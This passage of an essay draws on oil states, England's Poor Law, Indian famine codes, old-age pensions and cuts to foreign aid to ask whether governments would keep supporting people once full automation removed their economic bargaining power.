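The last mechanism is the modernisation effect. Economic growth usually moves people into factories and offices, and gives them schooling and specialised skills that "enhance their bargaining power against elites". Oil can make a country rich without these changes. Full automation could even take this bargaining power away from people who already have it.

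### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). He estimated how a country's fuel exports, as a percentage of GDP, affected its score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, its income per head, the Muslim share of its population and other factors. Each extra percentage point lowered the later score by about 0.035, so a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s would lose about 1.5 points.

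The predicted effect is much smaller in richer countries. A country of 20 million people that discovers an oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points if its income was $800 a head before the discovery, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Both figures allow for the oil making the country richer, which in itself favours democracy.

Ross found some support for the proposed mechanisms. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced oil's estimated effect on democracy by 17%. But the link faded when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier rather than one year earlier. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, though they did not clearly have more soldiers. Allowing for military spending reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 6%.

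Saudi Arabia and Norway differ in much more than oil, so comparisons between countries can mislead. A stricter method, fixed effects, compares each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect under this method.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons in a larger study in 2011, using data on resource income going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of them. It increased in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that resources did not make countries less democratic.

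Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue against this conclusion. An oil state's history does not show how democratic it would have become without oil. If its democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 while similar countries without oil go from 30 to 60, its own record shows progress even though it has fallen behind them.

Andersen and Ross also point out that foreign companies took most of the profits from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, host governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Ranjit Lall, who reanalysed the data using statistical estimates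 for missing values, also found that oil held back democracy only after the nationalisations.

Oil income has a modest effect on democracy, and the size of the effect depends on when it is assumed to have begun. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only 3–4.5% of the variation in democracy over time, even among the oil producers it affected.

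These studies mostly measured how much oil a country produced, but the theory is about how its government gets its money. For *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), Prichard, Salardi and Segal collected better figures on government revenue and found what they call the strongest evidence so far that resource wealth harms democracy. The harm came mainly from changes in the sources of government revenue, which took effect slowly. In Prichard and colleagues' 2014 working paper, more non-tax revenue was consistently associated with less democracy, but there was only mixed evidence that higher taxes made countries more democratic.

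Ross counts ordinary company taxes as tax revenue, and so do Prichard and colleagues. A government that lived on taxes from AI firms would therefore look like a normal tax-funded state in their data, even if it needed nothing from its citizens. The only taxpayers it would have to bargain with would be a few companies. The statistics are better evidence about a state that owned the AI systems itself than about one that taxed AI firms.

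Michael Herb, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has a different objection to the usual comparison of oil states with countries that became equally rich through industry. Without oil, Kuwait would probably be poor, and poor countries are less often democratic, so the comparison may make oil seem more harmful to democracy than it was. Prichard and colleagues report that in Herb's 2005 study, the link between oil and autocracy disappeared once he left resource wealth out of national income.

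### Effects on health and population

A government can become less democratic and still keep its people healthy. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) studied countries that first became resource-rich through major discoveries after 1950. Once extraction began, income per head rose, education improved and fewer infants died, while democratic institutions weakened.

Well-governed countries may be better at finding and producing oil, which would distort such results. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses differences in geology to address this problem, and also finds that oil makes countries richer and less democratic. *Resource Curse or Malthusian Trap?*, by Cotet and Tsui, uses the timing of oil discoveries and the size of the deposits, and finds little robust evidence that oil harms economic performance.

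Oil income also tended to make populations grow. Between 1960 and 2007, when changes in oil prices raised a country's growth in income per head by one percentage point over a decade, its population growth rose by about 0.1 points. Births increased, and fewer infants and children died.

Other comparisons are less favourable. Across 167 countries between 1961 and 2011, those with little petroleum reduced child mortality faster than those with a lot. Discoveries of giant oilfields between 1951 and 2010 were associated with higher infant mortality and shorter lives. The average effect of oil on health is therefore uncertain, but a slower fall in child deaths is much less severe than a shrinking population.

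Governments also vary widely around the average. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) finds that oil is especially harmful in non-democracies whose leaders do not expect to stay in power long. Such leaders spend more on their supporters and less on services for everyone. Equatorial Guinea is an exception, because the same president has ruled it since 1979.

### Equatorial Guinea, the Gulf, Norway and Alaska

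The table uses rounded figures for 2022–2024 from the World Bank, the United Nations and, for Alaska, American official statistics.

| Place | GDP per head | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Who receives the oil money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | 70 | Mainly the president's circle |
| Oman | $20,000 | 10 | Citizens, through public services and state jobs |
| Kuwait | $32,000 | 9 | Citizens, through state jobs, subsidies and services |
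| Norway | $87,000 | 2 | Residents, through public services and a national savings fund |
| Alaska | $95,000 | 7 (infants only) | Residents, through public services and a yearly dividend |

Equatorial Guinea and Oman were both very poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person per year. In Oman, deaths before age five fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109.

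Basic health care in a poor country costs very roughly $100 per person per year. That is a little over 1% of what Equatorial Guinea was earning per person from its resources, so its government could easily have paid for it. This weakens the hope that a very rich AI economy would provide for everyone simply because it would be cheap to do so.

But even this neglect did not make the population shrink. Child mortality in Equatorial Guinea has kept falling, and the country has more than twice as many people as in 2000, partly because of immigration. Families there could still work, farm and trade, which would be harder if machines had taken over paid work and the machines' owners had bought the land.

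Norway, the usual example of a country that handled oil well, has always needed taxpayers. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue, and the rest comes largely from an economy in which most adults work. Norway had also been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil. It puts its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per person and aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or some $9,000 per person. The fund could therefore become an important source of support if wages disappeared.

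Alaska comes closer to giving people a direct share. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend from a state fund built with oil money. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. After oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money each time, regardless of the formula in state law.

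In Sen's terms, Alaska's dividend is an entitlement whose size politicians can change every year. Voters have kept it from being abolished but have not been able to protect its value. Most Alaskans also have wages, and the federal government supports many of those who do not, so past cuts to the dividend do not show whether people with no other income could survive them.

### Citizens and migrant workers in the Gulf

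Only about a third of Kuwait's five million people are citizens, and in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) little more than a tenth are. Migrants do most of the work in construction, shops, transport and private homes, while about four-fifths of employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the state. Some of these state jobs are necessary, but many exist largely to distribute oil money.

Gulf states give more to their citizens than to migrants, even though they need the migrants' work more. Citizens receive secure jobs, subsidised housing and generous pensions. Migrants mostly receive wages, and their permission to stay usually depends on an employer. A migrant who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country.

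A country can depend on migrants as a group without depending on any one of them. If a builder from Nepal asks for more money, an employer can usually recruit someone else. A job gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace or can act together, and Gulf governments have restricted migrants' unions and strikes.

Even skilled workers could be forced out and replaced. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, about 400,000 Palestinians lived there, and many worked as teachers, engineers and officials. Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq. Many Palestinians fled during the occupation. After it ended, Kuwait expelled most of the others or pressed them to leave, then recruited replacements from elsewhere.

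The experience of Gulf citizens is more encouraging for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI. For about half a century, Gulf states have supported large numbers of citizens whose work contributed little to national income. These citizen populations have grown, and their child mortality is low. This is strong evidence that governments do not always abandon people they do not need economically.

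However, the arrangement works partly because it leaves most residents out. If citizens are a third of the population, sharing the same oil money with everyone would cut the amount per person by two-thirds. A government can also change who counts as a citizen. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, including many women who had gained it through marriage. It promised that these women would keep their social benefits, but without citizenship they have much less power to hold the government to that promise.

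### Why some rulers share more

Herb compared Kuwait with the UAE in *The Wages of Oil* (2014). Both have a lot of oil per citizen, but Kuwait had an influential elected parliament for most of the period after 1963 and the UAE never did. Herb traces the difference partly to 1961, when Iraq claimed the newly independent Kuwait. The ruling family needed support at home and abroad, so it agreed to a constitution with a parliament.

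Kuwaitis used their parliament to demand public jobs and higher pay. They also resisted business projects that would enrich a few owners and bring in more foreign workers. Emirati rulers had more freedom to build an economy around trade, property and tourism. Citizens of the UAE live well too, so a parliament can't be the only thing that makes rulers share wealth. But Kuwait's parliament gave citizens a way to defend their benefits until the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years.

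Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote at length, expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money for a small group unless they fear being overthrown in a revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar that neighbouring South Yemen supported. He fought the rebels and also built roads, schools and clinics. The president of Equatorial Guinea has faced plots, but no popular rebellion on that scale.

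A rough calculation shows what fear of revolt might be worth to citizens. If a ruler cares only about this year's money,

most the ruler would spend per person = reduction in the chance of overthrow × income at stake per person

Suppose a ruler would lose $8,000 per person if overthrown. If welfare would reduce the chance of overthrow by 10 percentage points, the ruler would spend up to $800 per person on it. If automated policing had already removed most of the danger, so that welfare would reduce the chance by only one point, the ruler would spend at most $80.

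If AI also makes the ruler's income 100 times larger, the same one-point reduction is worth $8,000 a person. A ruler that rich could therefore find it worth paying to avoid even a small threat from citizens. Citizens would lose this protection if the threat fell almost to zero, or if land and food prices rose as fast as the ruler's income.

### How well the oil comparison fits AI

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) take the comparison too far in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxes on the use of AI. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil, and write that most of these states' citizens "live in abject poverty". This is wrong for Oman and Saudi Arabia. Some Saudis are poor, and the government publishes little about them, but the country's income per person is about $35,000, and fewer than 10 in every 1,000 children die before age five.

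Venezuela fits the description better, but it became destitute as its oil income collapsed, after years of mismanagement and later under American sanctions. In 2021 about three-quarters of Venezuelans lived in extreme poverty, according to a local university survey, and nearly eight million people have left over the past decade or so. Equatorial Guinea is a much better example of the fear about AI, which is that governments will abandon people while the governments' own income is growing.

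Drago and Laine contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea and accept that fear of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. They doubt that the same thing would happen with AI, because rulers who share wealth out of fear can go back to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could leave them with little to fear.

The history of the Gulf is a partial answer to the first point. Omanis have kept their schools and hospitals in the fifty years since the country's rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. Rulers may have come to value their subjects' welfare, or they may have continued to fear unrest. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion for jobs, housing and other benefits. Because the danger of revolt never fully disappeared, nobody can tell how generous these governments would have been without it.

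Competition may also weaken the comparison between AI and oil. An oilfield keeps its value when a neighbouring country discovers another, unless the price of oil falls, whereas an AI company that stops improving its systems may lose its customers within months. If many companies sell similar systems, most of the gains could go to their customers or to owners of scarce land and energy, and no government or company would have an easy income like that from oil. This would make a rentier state less likely, but it would not give anyone a new reason to support people without work.

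### Guards, officials and foreign protectors

Rulers with oil wealth have always still needed some people. The shah of Iran, the country Mahdavy had written about, spent much of its oil wealth on the armed forces. In the autumn of 1978, striking oil workers cut production from about six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and the shah's last government fell. A few tens of thousands of oil workers and soldiers had a disproportionate influence on the outcome.

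Some rulers have tried to depend less on their own citizens by hiring foreign soldiers and police. Moroccan soldiers guarded the president of Equatorial Guinea after he seized power, and Bahrain has recruited police from Pakistan and other countries. Foreign guards have fewer local ties, but they still expect pay and can change sides, so a ruler has to keep at least the guards content.

Governments also need officials to collect customs duties, run the ministries and report trouble in the provinces, and these officials have families who use schools and hospitals. This need has forced rulers to share with a group much larger than their own relatives, though it has never guaranteed services for everyone, as Equatorial Guinea shows. No oil state has had machines that could replace its soldiers, police and officials.

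Oil states have depended on foreigners for protection as well. Iraq overran Kuwait within two days in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States restored Kuwait's government seven months later. This dependence hasn't reliably protected citizens, because foreign governments have often supported oil-rich rulers who treated people badly. It has occasionally helped them, because rulers who sell oil abroad usually also keep money and property there, which other governments can seize. In 2021 the American government directed about $26 million recovered from the son of Equatorial Guinea's president to Covid-19 vaccines and medicines for people in that country. A ruler whose machines produced everything at home would have less abroad to seize.

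## Institutions that kept people without income alive

Oil let some governments support people without taxing anyone. Elsewhere, taxpayers usually had to fund relief for people without income, though they might have preferred to keep the money. Some countries still funded it for centuries, including for people who would never work again.

### The English Poor Law

In medieval England a bad harvest killed rich people as well as poor ones. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2010), in *Living Standards and Mortality since the Middle Ages*, used records of more than 12,000 payments by heirs taking over dead tenants' land and about 1,800 crown inquiries held after nobles died. When farm labourers' real wages (what their pay could buy) fell by 10%, tenants' deaths rose by about 10% over that year and the next. Nobles' deaths rose by a similar proportion, although nobles had enough to eat. Hungry people wandered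 in search of work or charity and spread disease to rich and poor.

Monasteries were the main source of charity. A monastery typically set aside the income from one manor for the poor, so it had less to give after a bad harvest, when more people needed help.

Parliament passed laws for a national system of relief in the 1590s, and in the 1620s the government began to make parishes apply them. Each parish taxed local property and supported its own poor. Most of the money went to old people, disabled people and mothers whose husbands had died or left, but some went to families struggling with illness, unemployment or high food prices. By 1700 relief cost about 1% of national income, enough to support 5% of the population completely. By 1800 it cost about 2%.

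Burial records from 310 parishes show how the link between wages and deaths changed. The table gives the sum of Kelly and Ó Gráda's estimates for the two years after a 10% fall in real wages.

| Period | Rise in deaths |
|---|---|
| 1540–1600 | 8% |
| 1601–1650 | 5% |
| 1651–1700 | 1% |
| 1701–1750 | 9% |
| 1751–1800 | 1% |

England's Old Poor Law coped with steep rises in wheat prices in the 1690s, 1709 and 1800. It failed in 1728–30 and 1740–42, when bad harvests coincided with epidemics that left many people too ill to work.

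Better living standards cannot explain the improvement before 1700, because real wages were lower then than a century earlier. Wages in London were more than 50% higher than elsewhere, yet falls in wages kept raising deaths there until about 1750. London began to organise relief seriously only in the 1720s. This evidence is mostly about timing, and parishes were also getting better at isolating people with infectious diseases, which could also have reduced deaths. But even Thomas Malthus, who thought the poor laws did great harm, conceded in 1800 that they had probably helped England through that year's shortage.

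Cuts to relief provide a more direct test. In 1834 Parliament set out to limit help to people who entered workhouses, and to end allowances that topped up low wages according to family size and the price of bread. Payments fell by 47% in four years, according to *The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality* (Szreter, Mooney and colleagues). *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* (Green, Mesevage and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cuts raised deaths at ages one to four by 8–10% and shortened rural life expectancy by 2–4%. *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (King's College London, 2025) reports that the loss of family allowances was a key cause. Most of the children's parents were farm labourers, whose work the country still needed.

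### Famine codes in India

Drought caused most famines in nineteenth-century India by stopping work in the fields, which left labourers without wages, often while other regions had plenty of grain. In 1861 a British official described these disasters as "rather famines of work than of food". In 1880, after two decades of improvised and often late relief, a commission recommended that every province adopt a written famine code.

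The codes worked roughly like this:

1. Officials watched for warning signs. *Ending Famine in India* lists wandering paupers, shrinking charity and credit, rising crime, and people and cattle on the move.
2. If the signs were bad, they opened "test works" at a very low wage. A rush of labourers showed that the need was real.
3. They then opened large public works, such as roads and canals, and hired everyone who came. The wage was just enough to live on, and officials relied on private traders to bring in grain once people had money to buy it.
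4. People who could not work received free food or money after an official had looked into their case.

Indian taxpayers paid for famine relief, and the government wanted to save lives as cheaply as possible. Instead of using a means test, it required people to do hard work for low pay. Drèze (1988) explains in *Famine Prevention in India* that officials had also tried offering relief only far from people's homes, or only to those who moved into a poorhouse. Many people stayed away until they were too weak to survive.

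Famines were frequent in the 20 years before the commission's report. Between 1880 and 1896, local crop failures did not develop into major famines. Harvests failed across most of India in 1896–97 and again in 1899–1900, and a very large number of people died. Wages on the public works were too low to keep people healthy, and the government refused to stop grain exports or arrange imports. There were few famines after that until the Bengal famine of 1943.

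Official figures show food production per head falling by about a third between the 1890s and the early 1940s, so more food does not explain why famines became rarer. But Drèze acknowledges that it would be hard to prove the codes were responsible. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy gives more credit to better statistics and scientific knowledge, which helped governments predict and respond to famines. The two explanations overlap, because the codes specified what information officials should collect and how to use it.

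Bengal's code failed in 1943 because the provincial government, for political reasons, never made the declaration that would have obliged it to act.

### Guaranteed work

After independence in 1947, Indian states kept the codes but renamed them "scarcity manuals", and the government became more willing to import and distribute grain itself. The hardest test came in Maharashtra, a state of about 50 million people, where the rains failed repeatedly between 1970 and 1973. At the peak, relief works employed nearly five million people.

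Drèze considers this one of the most successful relief efforts of its kind, but warns that it was not typical of India. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that there were about 130,000 excess deaths despite the relief, or roughly one person in 400. The Bengal famine killed about one in 20.

The relief was often harsh. *1972-73*, a critical account by Deepak (1974), reports that relief works opened only when officials estimated an area's crop at less than a quarter of normal. A Maharashtra minister admitted that a few people had earned no more than a tenth of a rupee for a day of breaking stones.

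Maharashtra later turned this emergency measure into a legal right to work, funded partly by a tax on people with regular jobs. In 2005 India's parliament passed a law promising every rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. In December 2025 it replaced that law with one that promises 125 days but makes most states pay 40% of the cost. Swaminomics' *Drought relief*, by an Indian newspaper columnist, argues that rural employment did more to end mass starvation than the higher yields of the Green Revolution, because the grain available per person hardly rose.

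These schemes did not depend on private employers wanting the labour. The roads and canals were useful, but the work mainly served to identify who needed money. A government could therefore run such a scheme even if machines built better roads, though it would then be paying people to do pointless work.

### Old-age pensions

Pensions do not require recipients to work. Britain's first state pension began in January 1909 and paid most recipients five shillings a week, about 22% of average earnings, from the age of 70. It was limited to people with low incomes, who could apply at a post office. By 1911, almost 60% of people over 70 in England and Wales received it. *Pension Incentives and Labor Supply* (Giesecke and Jaeger, 2021) reports that nearly all the money came from taxes on roughly the richest 1%.

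Old people who asked for poor relief often had to live in a workhouse, and they lost the right to vote, but the pension carried neither penalty. Many claimants had already stopped earning, since only 46% of people aged 69 were working or looking for work. That proportion fell by six percentage points at age 70.

The evidence that early pensions saved lives is mixed. Jäger (2019), in *The Introduction of Social Pensions and Elderly Mortality*, studied nine countries that introduced pensions for the poor before 1939 and four that did not. He compared deaths among old people with deaths among the middle-aged in the same country and among old people in countries without such pensions. He found no sign that pensions reduced deaths. But Schacht-Picozzi and Jäger (2026), in *Can Pensions Save Lives?*, found that deaths among old people fell in England and Wales after 1909, and fell more in counties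 with more pensioners. They think pensions let people live in less crowded homes and retire from dangerous jobs. The later study is better evidence for Britain because it uses differences between counties that national averages hide.

Estimates for the American programme of 1935 are even further apart. *Quantifying the mortality impact of the 1935 old-age assistance* (Galofré-Vilà, McKee and Stuckler, 2022) reports that it cut deaths among people over 65 by 30–39%. That is hard to believe if it refers to the whole age group, because only about 18% of them received payments. Even if recipients were twice as likely to die as other old people, they would have accounted for about 30% of deaths, so the programme would have had to prevent nearly all of their deaths. *Welfare Spending and Mortality Rates for the Elderly* (Stoian and Fishback) used data from 75 cities and found little effect. It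 suggests that the programme mostly took on old people who were already getting general relief.

A recent study's findings fall between these results. *Effects of Noncontributory Pensions on Older Adult Mortality in Rural Mexico*, by Menares, Dow and colleagues, found that a pension reduced women's deaths by 5.5%, but could not determine whether it helped men. Pensions have probably saved more lives where old people had little other help.

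### Does democracy prevent famine?

Sen argued that no major famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy with regular elections, opposition parties and a free press. Famines usually threaten only a small part of a population, so a government can afford to prevent them. Sen thought a government facing voters and journalists would not dare to let one happen.

The contrast between China and India is Sen's main example. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged China's farms into huge communes and moved millions of farm workers into steelmaking and construction. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain based on those figures, exporting about four million tons in 1959. Newspapers repeated the false figures, and Mao dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. Famine killed an estimated 15 to 45 million people between 1959 and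 1961, and a middle estimate of 30 million is 4% to 5% of the population. India was also very poor, but it has had no famine on anything like that scale since 1947.

The Chinese famine is also evidence against the idea that being needed protects people. Most of the dead were peasants, who grew the food the government depended on. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that death rates were higher in regions that produced more grain per person. Peasants could not strike, leave or vote, so the state's need for their work gave them no leverage. Even this famine did not start a lasting population decline. According to official figures, China's population fell by about 13 million in two years and regained its earlier level in 1962.

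India and China differ in many ways besides democracy, so comparisons within India are useful. Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared Indian states over more than three decades. When food production fell by 10%, a state with average newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more public food, and one with high circulation about 2.3% more. Newspapers in local languages accounted for this difference. States with more active voters also responded more. This supports Sen's explanation, although the study measured relief rather than deaths.

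Critics object that the word "functioning" makes Sen's claim almost impossible to disprove. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) points out that Sen once included Zimbabwe, in effect a one-party state, among the countries that had avoided famine through democracy. British India also had few famines between 1901 and 1942, when most Indians had no vote, so administrative rules can do much to prevent famine without democracy.

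There are possible counterexamples as well:

- Many researchers classify the food crisis of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar as a famine. World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* cites an explanation by Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, who argue that the government did little about a well-publicised problem because the people affected were few and politically weak.
- Malawi had competing parties and a free press in 2002, when a famine killed somewhere between several hundred and 3,000 people. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, blames worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom the government relied.

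Neither disaster killed nearly as many people as the great famines, so Sen's claim about major famines still looks broadly right. The two cases suggest that elections protect people less when those people have little political influence or their government has no money. A free press is not enough either, since Ireland had newspapers and elected MPs in the 1840s, but hardly any of the people who starved could vote.

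Democracy has done much less to reduce chronic hunger than to prevent famine. Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that if India had had China's lower death rate, about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. Over eight years, that adds up to more deaths than the Chinese famine caused. Around 2020, more than a third of Indian children under five were too short for their age, a sign of long-term undernourishment. The press covers famines, but it rarely covers a child who dies of an infection because she never had enough to eat. If full automation slowly made food and housing less affordable, the result might look more like India's chronic hunger than like a famine, and voters might tolerate it for decades.

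### Why rulers and taxpayers paid

Employers had a reason to keep workers alive between busy seasons. The economic historian George Boyer argues that farmers in southern England used poor relief to keep labourers in the village over the winter, because other taxpayers shared the cost. Employers would lose this reason under full automation.

However, the need for workers has also been a reason to keep relief low. The reformers of 1834 wanted to push people into jobs, and the Indian commission of 1880 worried that generous wages on public works would "drain the labour market". If nobody needed workers, governments would no longer have this reason to keep relief low.

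The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to grant their subjects rights in return for taxes and soldiers. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that governments taxed the rich most heavily during and after wars with mass armies. Many people thought that if ordinary men had to risk their lives, the rich should at least pay more. That argument would no longer apply if machines did the fighting. But relief does not always depend on a need for soldiers. Britain introduced pensions for people over 70 six years before the First World War, and kept expanding them after it abolished conscription around 1960.

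*Fear of revolt.* *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why elites who feared revolution gave people the vote instead of just money. Suppose the rich would pay each poor family £100 in a year when revolution threatened, and nothing in other years. If revolution threatened one year in five, the family could expect an average of £20 a year, so a revolution that would bring it £50 a year would still be tempting. The vote is worth more than these occasional payments because voters can also tax the rich in years without a threat.

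*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen) found strong support for the idea that fear of revolution led European elites to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat. Poor relief may also have reduced the danger, since *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (Greif and Iyigun, 2012) found less unrest in English counties that spent more on the poor between 1650 and 1830. Fear of revolt, which also made some oil-rich rulers generous, could outlast the need for people's work, but it probably wouldn't survive cheap automated policing. By the same logic, an elite that no longer feared revolt could take the vote away again.

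*Fear of disease.* English landowners had good reason to keep hungry people from wandering and spreading infections. This reason applied whether or not they needed anyone's labour, and it would still apply to rich people who lived near poor ones. It would be weaker if the rich could rely on vaccines or live far away, and it would not apply to AI systems at all.

The economic historian Peter Lindert connects the growth of welfare spending to the spread of voting rights and to ageing populations. Jäger reports that Lindert found higher pension spending between 1880 and 1930 in countries with more old people, but that a later study could not use such factors to explain which countries adopted pensions first. Recipients' own votes cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Britain's first pensioners were women, who could not vote in national elections. Many of them, however, had sons who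 could vote and who no longer had to support them alone. People's votes keep their legal force when they lose their jobs, so the electoral motive for welfare could survive full automation for as long as officials, courts and security forces obeyed elected governments.

Religious and moral duty is the only one of these motives that doesn't depend on getting something in return, so in principle automation would not affect it. On its own it has been unreliable. Medieval charity did not stop bad harvests from killing people, and the reformers of 1834 believed it was morally right to cut relief. Duty has worked better when people turned it into a tax that everyone had to pay.

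Most relief had several motives. Drèze could not establish why Britain became so determined to prevent famines in India, but lists political stability, tax revenue, public opinion in Britain and compassion as possible reasons. The recipients had almost no votes and little individual bargaining power, but they were the colony's workers and taxpayers. This history therefore cannot show how well compassion alone would have worked.

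### What made relief last

The Old Poor Law lasted more than 200 years, partly because it gave people a legal claim to relief and its funding could grow with need. A parish could raise its tax after a bad harvest, whereas a monastery had less income to share out. The tax fell on property, which would be an advantage under full automation if wages disappeared and land rents rose.

Local funding may run out when everyone in a place loses work at once. Many American states could not or would not support their old people during the Depression. When the federal government began to match their spending in 1936, payments grew rapidly and spread to states that had offered nothing, as Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* describes.

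As with Alaska's dividend, a legal right to support does not guarantee the amount. English paupers still had a right to relief after 1834, but it was worth about half as much as before. Payments are safer if they start automatically when the crop falls below a fixed level, or when a certain number of people ask for work, than if a minister must first declare an emergency. The crop rule still depends on officials measuring the harvest honestly, which Chinese officials did not do in 1959.

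Recent British policy suggests that it also matters who receives the money. Szreter and colleagues point out that the government froze benefits for people of working age from 2016 to 2020 and limited support for larger families. During the same years, it raised the state pension annually by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and nearly everyone expects to become one. The government gave more protection to people whose work the economy no longer needed. But many voters believe that pensioners have earned their money through a lifetime of work, and people who had never had the chance to work could not make that claim.

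## Aid to people who can offer nothing in return

Poor and old people supported by their own countries have usually had votes, or relatives and employers who wanted them alive. A child with malaria in Burkina Faso has no such leverage over a taxpayer in Ohio. Foreign health and food aid is therefore the closest present-day test of whether people will support strangers with almost nothing to bargain with. Deep cuts since 2025 have also shown what happens when donors withdraw.

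### What donors gave and what they gained

In 2024 the main donor governments gave $215.1 billion in aid, or 0.34% of their combined national income, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Some of this paid for schools and roads, and some paid for hosting refugees in the donor countries.

*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States gave 0.24% of its national income in aid in 2023 and Norway gave 1.09%. The two largest items in American aid were humanitarian relief, at $9.9 billion, and health, at $9.5 billion. Together they cost about $58 a year for each American.

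Donors have given a smaller share of their income as they have become richer. In the early 1960s they gave about 0.5%. Their income per person has more than tripled since then, so the amount they give has still grown.

Donors also got something in return. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), founded in 1961, favoured countries that mattered to American strategy, and it promoted trade that helped American firms. Treating infections abroad can stop them from spreading. But these motives do not explain why the United States paid for HIV treatment for millions of poor villagers, a programme that evangelical Christians strongly supported. Since aid had several motives, goodwill alone would probably provide less.

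### Projections of deaths from the cuts

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid. In March it announced it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, and in July the agency closed. Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that these cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

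Cavalcanti and colleagues first studied 133 countries between 2001 and 2021, grouping them by how much USAID spent per person each year. The lowest group received less than $2 and the highest at least $7.10. After adjusting for factors such as income, sanitation and health spending, they found that the highest level of funding was associated with a death rate 15% lower than the lowest level, and 32% lower among children under five. Funding had no clear association with deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect. From these results, they calculated that USAID had prevented 91.8 million deaths.

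They then used the same associations to project future deaths. One simulation kept funding at its 2023 level, and the other cut it by 83% in 2025 and ended it from 2026. The 14 million figure is the difference in deaths between the two simulations. The projection is sound only if aid caused the earlier fall in deaths, withdrawing aid reverses the effect, and nobody replaces the money.

Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calls the study "statistical nonsense". If death rates at each age had stayed at their 2001 level, about 160 million more people would have died worldwide by 2021, so the study credits USAID with preventing 58% of those deaths. Reason also points to a later paper from the same research group, *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), which covers aid from all donors and associates high levels of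 aid with a 23% lower death rate. USAID provided about a sixth of all aid, yet the earlier study estimated an effect two-thirds as large. The later paper projects 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 if aid keeps falling at its current pace, and 22.6 million if the cuts are severe.

Countries that receive a lot from USAID often receive a lot from other donors too. The main model does not adjust for other donors' money, so its estimate of USAID's effect may include theirs. That would explain much of the mismatch. Reason goes too far in claiming that the study only correlated a rising trend with a falling one, because the study compared countries with different amounts of funding. Its result does seem to depend on how it grouped those countries. A partial reproduction in the discussion of the LessWrong post *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* gave much weaker results when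 it grouped countries separately for each year, though it lacked most of the study's adjustments.

The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank in Washington, used a simpler method:

lives lost = lives saved per dollar × dollars cut

The Center estimated that saving a life had cost $3,457 in health aid and $17,837 in humanitarian and food aid. American spending on these two kinds of aid fell by a little over $5 billion in 2025, which implies between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths that year, depending on whether 2025 is compared with 2023 or 2024. The Lancet study projected 1.8 million deaths for the same year. The Center's estimate leaves out any replacement funding from other donors and assumes that officials cut effective and ineffective programmes alike.

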